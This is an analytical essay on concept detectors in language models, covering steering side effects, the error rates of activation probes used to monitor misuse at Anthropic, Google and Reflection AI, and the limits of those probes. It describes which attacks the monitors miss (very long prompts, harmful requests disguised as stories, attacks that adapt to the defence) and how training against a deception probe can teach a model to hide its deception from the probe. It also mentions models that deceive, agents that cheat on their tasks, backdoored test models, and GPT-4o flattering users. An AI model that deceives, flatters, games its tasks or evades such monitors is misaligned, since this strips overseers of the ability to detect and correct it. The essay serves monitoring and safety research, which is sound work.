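In the earlier estimate, eight stories per side gave a direction with a cosine of roughly 0.66 to the concept's direction. Steering with a direction this imprecise moves the activations further at right angles to the concept's direction than along it, but it could still visibly change a topic or style. Forcing the Golden Gate Bridge feature to a high value made Claude 3 Sonnet bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations, even though the feature also responds weakly to other landmarks.

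The sideways movement matters less if it is random. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that steering with random directions, at strengths that kept the text readable, changed ratings of a model's behaviour by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. Directions fitted to real behaviours had much larger side effects. Errors are therefore more dangerous when they point towards another concept, as they would if a direction for "trust" also contained a general direction for good conduct.

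Strong steering causes a separate problem, even with a perfect direction. In AxBench, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions, whichever steering method was used. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes that training leaves typical activations in a limited region where the model works reliably, and that strong steering pushes them out of it. The paper assumes this region exists instead of deriving it, but the idea is consistent with the repetitive text that strong steering often produces.

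Ong and colleagues measured side effects by steering three models towards around 50 behaviours each and rating the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and rated behaviours showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance. Steering that made answers more elaborate tended to increase initiative and explanation and reduce concision.

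Steering towards one behaviour can increase a second, even when steering towards the second reduces the first. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The difference between reading and writing directions offers a partial explanation. In a linear model, adding behaviour A's writing direction changes the reading of B by r_B · s_A, while adding B's changes the reading of A by r_A · s_B, and these two numbers can have different signs.

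The cosine between two steering directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict when steering along one affects the other's behavior more than the reverse. In experiments by Ong and colleagues, measures of this kind explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A low cosine with the direction for refusing harmful requests did not indicate that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

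Their alternative estimates how a push will travel through the next few layers, then applies a probe for each of the other behaviours to the result. In 68% to 78% of cases, it correctly predicted whether a flagged side effect would be an increase or a decrease, without steering the model. This could help people decide what to test first, but roughly a quarter of the predictions were wrong, so they would still have to steer the model and measure any behaviour that mattered.

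## Which uses tolerate an approximate detector

Whether a concept detector is good enough depends on how much harm its false alarms and misses do, and on whether a later step catches them. Forecasts of side effects that are wrong a quarter of the time can still help people decide what to measure first, because the measurements expose the wrong forecasts. A researcher who opens 100 flagged documents and finds 60 of them irrelevant wastes an afternoon. If a company uses the same detector to close 100 accounts without review, 60 customers wrongly lose their accounts.

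### Two checks in a row

Monitoring usually means scanning all of a model's traffic for something rare. Suppose a million requests arrive and 100 of them are harmful. A probe with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 95 of the harmful requests and 9,999 of the others, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. A company that refused every flagged request would turn away about 10,000 legitimate ones. Sending flagged requests to a second check does much less damage, and that check can be slow and expensive because it reads only about 1% of the traffic.

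If the second check has the same error rates as the probe and its errors are independent of the probe's, it flags about 90 of the 95 harmful requests and 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Nearly half of the final alarms are then correct. Overall recall falls to 90%, and improving the second check cannot recover the five harmful requests that the probe missed. A low threshold for the first check therefore makes sense, even though it produces more false alarms at that stage.

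These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. Let f be the false-positive rate of each check, and let φ be the correlation between their false alarms, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both checks make exactly the same ones. The second check then repeats this share of the first one's false alarms:

f + φ(1 − f)

The table assumes that the two checks together still catch 90 harmful requests.

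| Correlation between false alarms | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 3,070 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two checks' errors leaves about eleven times as many false alarms as independent errors would. Some correlation is likely, because certain harmless requests resemble harmful ones by any measure. For example, a security engineer may ask how to break into a network they protect. Two checks trained on the same labels can also learn the same labelling mistakes.

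### Monitors at Anthropic and Google

AI companies have built such systems mainly because checking every conversation with a second language model is expensive. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic used separate models to check users' prompts and its model's answers. This added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations.

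A probe takes far less computation than a separate model because the monitored model has already computed the activations the probe uses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model takes about 8 billion.

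Their newer system applies a linear probe to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores the exchange as the model writes, using a running average so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. If the average crosses a threshold, a separate classifier made from a smaller Claude model also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses.

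Anthropic ran the system for a month in shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The full system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that read every exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues' system flags only 0.05% of all traffic, so its false-positive rate can't be much above that. They don't report how many of the flagged requests were harmful, so the exact error rate is unknown. The evidence about misses comes from people paid to attack the system. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. An earlier system had 13 such failures in 695,000 attempts. The new rate is about a quarter of the old one,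 but one failure is too few to establish an improvement. By the usual statistical standard, the true rate could be somewhat higher than the old one.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the probe's errors were independent of other classifiers' errors. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier blocked more attacks than either did alone. This is good evidence that reading activations adds something to reading text. But the comparison used attacks, so it provides little evidence about whether the probe and the text classifier also raise different false alarms on harmless traffic, which the table above depends on.

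Google's results show how much error rates vary with the kind of request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The table compares the probe they selected with an ordinary linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the request as text.

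| | Selected probe | Linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Spread over several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
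| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Disguised as part of a story | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. One harmful sentence in a prompt of up to a million tokens barely changes that average. Using the highest scores instead causes false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a stray high score. One probe of this type flagged 82% of very long harmless prompts. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It was trained only on shorter prompts, which avoided a 22-fold increase in the cost of training.

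Even the selected probe's recall varies with the type of attack. It caught almost 98% of attacks that used known jailbreaks but only 58% of those disguised as part of a story, so a company that quoted a single figure would be assuming a particular mix of attacks.

False alarms from the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash are correlated because both monitors have much higher false-positive rates on questions about security than on ordinary coding requests. Suppose a system refuses only what both monitors flag, and it receives a million harmless requests, of which 2% are questions about security and the rest are ordinary coding requests. Even if the monitors' errors are independent within each group, the system refuses about 210 of these requests, and about 190 of those are questions about security. Multiplying the two overall false-positive rates would predict only 47 refusals.

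Kramár and colleagues accepted the probe's decision when its score was very high or very low, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash only for scores in between. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower measured error than the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap, and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash on everything.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of a percentage point of missed attacks. The two percentages refer to groups of very different sizes. If 100 of a million requests are attacks, one percentage point is about 10,000 false alarms or a single missed attack, so this weighting counts a missed attack about 1,000 times as heavily as a false alarm.

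### Monitors for agents, deception and new concerns

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, are harder to monitor because one session can mix harmless and harmful steps. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for an agent model from their company, Reflection AI. They trained it on about a million labelled session chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. The probe keeps a running memory of the session, so its score at each token also reflects earlier messages.

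With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, detected 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe because a language model judge had labelled both the training and the test chunks. The probe could therefore learn the judge's labelling patterns, while Kimi K3 received only a written policy. The test also left out chunks that the judge didn't label conclusively, which are probably among the hardest.

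Whether the probe or the text monitors did better depended on the material. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged 0.56%, while three text monitors each flagged at most 0.09%. The text monitors also better separated harmful from harmless single requests when few false alarms were allowed. The probe did best on long sessions full of tool use, where rereading everything takes the most compute.

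Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against the unmonitored agent. The share of attempts that both succeeded and escaped detection fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, although 16 of 88 harmful tasks still had at least one undetected success. The attacker had prepared these attacks without feedback from the probe, so one who could test attempts against it might do better. Kramár and colleagues likewise report that their methods didn't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

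Other probes look for situations or intentions instead of forbidden topics. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to find conversations that could lead to serious harm, and combined probes with monitors that need more computation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites that paper's estimate that a probe needs about a millionth as much computation as a separate language model used as a monitor.

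Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested linear probes for deception on the same model in 2025. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. At these rates, which are close to those in the worked example, the probes would raise about 100 false alarms for every correct one if one response in 10,000 were deceptive. The researchers judged the probes insufficient as a robust defence. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes for agents that cheat on their tasks, based on an internal signal that accompanies the cheating. A monitor based on such a signal can be useful even if the signal isn't the intention to cheat, but its error rates then need rechecking whenever the tasks change.

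A new concern may arise before anyone has labelled examples of it. For such cases, Shone and Dunlap tried using a model's existing neurons as detectors. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by their written descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their effect on the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could serve as a first check while people collect labels to train a classifier.

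Changing what the model reads can also help a probe handle unfamiliar material. *Prompted to Discriminate* appended an instruction to classify the input, then applied a probe to the resulting activations. This consistently improved detection on chat benchmarks absent from the probe's training data. Even an instruction with a meaningless criterion made the probe rank malicious inputs higher, and naming the real criterion improved precision when few false alarms were acceptable. Why a meaningless criterion helps is still unknown.

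### Rankings and leads

A probe that raises too many false alarms to be used for automatic refusals can still be very useful for finding examples in a collection, because a person can check each one it flags. In the worked example, one request in 10,000 is harmful, compared with about one in 106 of the requests the probe flags. A person reading only flagged requests would find harmful ones about 94 times as fast as by reading requests at random.

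Starting from the top of the ranking usually makes the search even faster. AlexNet's Monarch butterfly unit had 59 Monarchs among its top 60 images, so it would be excellent for finding a first batch of Monarch photographs, though it would miss most of the others. About half of the top web and chat passages that Scherbakov and colleagues retrieved with their vectors clearly expressed the intended concept, which is a high enough share for a person to pick out the relevant ones.

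The examples found this way are biased toward those the detector already handles well. A new detector trained only on the top results can miss the same kinds of examples as the old one. Adding examples from lower in the ranking and from a different kind of search reduces this problem.

Counting how often a concept occurs is more demanding. If people know a detector's recall r and false-positive rate f, they can correct the share of cases it flags:

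share with the concept = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Small errors in f hardly matter when a concept is common. Suppose 30% of documents contain the concept and r is 95%. If we take f to be 1% when it is really 1.1%, the formula gives 30.1%. But if only 0.01% of documents contain the concept, the same error makes the formula give about 0.12%, nearly twelve times the true figure.

In an audit, a feature can suggest an explanation that people then test by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations that pointed to a problem in the training data, and they confirmed it by finding the faulty examples. Their conclusion didn't depend on the descriptions being accurate in general. A false description would have led to a fruitless search.

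Shone and Dunlap looked for leads by comparing each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. They studied models deliberately given unwanted behaviours, including backdoors, which a particular input triggers. The comparison helped an auditor find what the retraining had changed. Every model in these experiments had something to find, so an auditor could keep looking after a false lead. In an ordinary model, a series of false leads could mean either that the method had failed or that there was no hidden behaviour.

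### Reusing features without naming them

In transfer learning, nobody has to know what any feature means. People take a network trained on a large dataset, replace its last layer, and train the new layer on a smaller one, such as photographs of healthy and diseased leaves. The new layer gives every neuron its own weight, so a neuron that responds to two unrelated things can still be useful if other neurons help to tell them apart.

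The names given to units matter little here. When Zhou and colleagues rotated AlexNet's representation, they destroyed most of the matches between single units and concepts, but accuracy barely changed once they had retrained the later layers. How a layer groups objects can still matter when labels are scarce. Muttenthaler and colleagues made vision models group objects more as people do, which improved learning from a single example per category in most of their tests. In language models, Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons learned in the original training, so some of what transfers may be recognisable.

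Transfer learning has a built-in check for errors, because testing on new examples directly measures the accuracy people care about. The check works only if the test resembles later use. If all the diseased leaves came from one farm, the network could rely on that farm's soil in both the training and test photographs, just as a horse detector can rely on grass.

### Absence and individual cases

A detector's silence is much weaker evidence than its alarms can be, unless people know its recall on the kind of case they are worried about. If the detector raises no alarm, the odds that the concept is present change to

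odds afterwards = odds before × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a transcript contains deception. If a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate doesn't flag the transcript, that chance falls to about 0.6%. If the detector's recall on this kind of deception is 50%, the chance falls only to about 5%. People can't measure recall on a kind of deception they have no examples of, and that is often the kind they most want to rule out.

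Removing every instance of something is harder than finding most of them. If a training collection contains 20 documents with dangerous instructions, a detector with 95% recall and independent misses has only a 36% chance of catching all 20. A detector that makes no errors in a test may also have an error rate above zero. One of the text monitors that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of the 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 0.12%, which could still mean 1,200 false alarms in a million sessions.

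Unlearning methods retrain a model to forget hazardous knowledge, and people often test them by checking that the model can no longer answer questions about it. In an example from Shone and Dunlap, most of the methods used to make models forget material about cyberattacks appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and neurons helped to show how. Internal evidence can therefore refute a claim that knowledge is absent, but finding no such neurons would not have proved that the knowledge was gone.

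Approximate detectors are also poorly suited to decisions about individuals. In the worked example, if each person sent one request, 100 of the 190 people whose requests raise an alarm even after two independent checks have done nothing wrong. The risk of a false alarm grows with repeated use. Someone who sends 100 harmless requests to a probe with a 1% false-positive rate has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of harmless sessions flagged, because a single false alarm can interrupt a whole session.

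The same people trigger false alarms repeatedly. In the calculation from Google's figures, security questions made up 2% of harmless requests and about 90% of refusals. A rule that suspended anyone after three alarms would therefore affect security professionals most, and their repeated alarms would seem to confirm each other. Asking them to rephrase a question is a minor inconvenience. Before closing an account or reporting someone, a human reviewer would need to read the conversation and base the decision on it, using the alarm only as a reason to look.

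Reading activations can also produce claims about people that they never made. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions can reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation when these can be inferred from the context. Such guesses may be right often enough to help explain a model's answer, but they are a bad basis for treating someone differently, especially since the person can't easily find and correct a mistake.

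### Training against a detector

People could also use a detector during training, by penalising a model whenever a deception probe gives a high score. Gradient descent then favours any change to the weights that lowers the score. The model may become less deceptive, or its activations may change so that the probe no longer detects its deception. The penalty is the same in both cases, so it doesn't steer training towards making the model less deceptive.

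A probe's score is evidence of deception because the two were correlated in the examples used to test the probe. Training against the score changes the network in whatever way lowers the score, so the error rates measured on the original network no longer apply. A low score after training is therefore weak evidence that the deception has gone, even if the probe was excellent at the start.

A weaker form of the same problem can arise without any penalty. If a company trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest deception score, it selects partly for honesty and partly for versions on which the probe fails. This may do little harm if the probe is accurate and the company compares only a few versions. The more versions it compares, the more the lowest score is likely to reflect the probe's errors.

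Penalising a model with a detector's score may still work as intended if being honest is the easiest way to lower that score. Alfano and colleagues want to investigate whether their probe could provide a useful training signal, and they call its robustness under such use an open question. Answering it requires measures that the training didn't optimise, such as the model's behaviour in new situations or the score from a separate detector kept only for testing. They point out that written reasoning has the same weakness, since it can become less informative when people train a model against a monitor that reads it.

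### As written reasoning becomes less informative

The main argument for using activation monitors despite their errors is that the alternatives are getting worse. Many current monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Anthropic's interpretability team expects these monitors to become less reliable, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

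Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey describes a shift towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, including investigations into why a model misbehaved and monitors that read activations. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

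Potts (2025) takes a more cautious position in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. To assess the risk of a particular model, Potts would rely mainly on a massive effort to provoke bad behaviour, with analysis of activations in support. One reason was that when GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed the problem from its answers and corrected it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. But Potts also expected behavioural tests to start failing as situations became more adversarial, and therefore recommended investing in interpretability.

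These positions differ less than they seem to, because both allow activation monitors to add to other evidence. An extra monitor can be worthwhile even if it is less accurate than the existing one, provided it catches cases the existing one misses and something else checks its alarms. Results from Anthropic's classifiers support this for jailbreaks. There is less evidence for deception, where an undetected case may leave nothing in the text for a person to find later.

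The decline of written reasoning makes activation monitors more necessary but no more accurate, and it may make them harder to build. Alfano and colleagues could label a million chunks because a language model could read each conversation and judge whether it was harmful. If a model deceives people without leaving signs in the text, a language model can't label the deception by reading it. Researchers then have to rely on cases in which they instructed or trained a model to deceive, and a probe fitted to those cases may miss deception that arises in another way.
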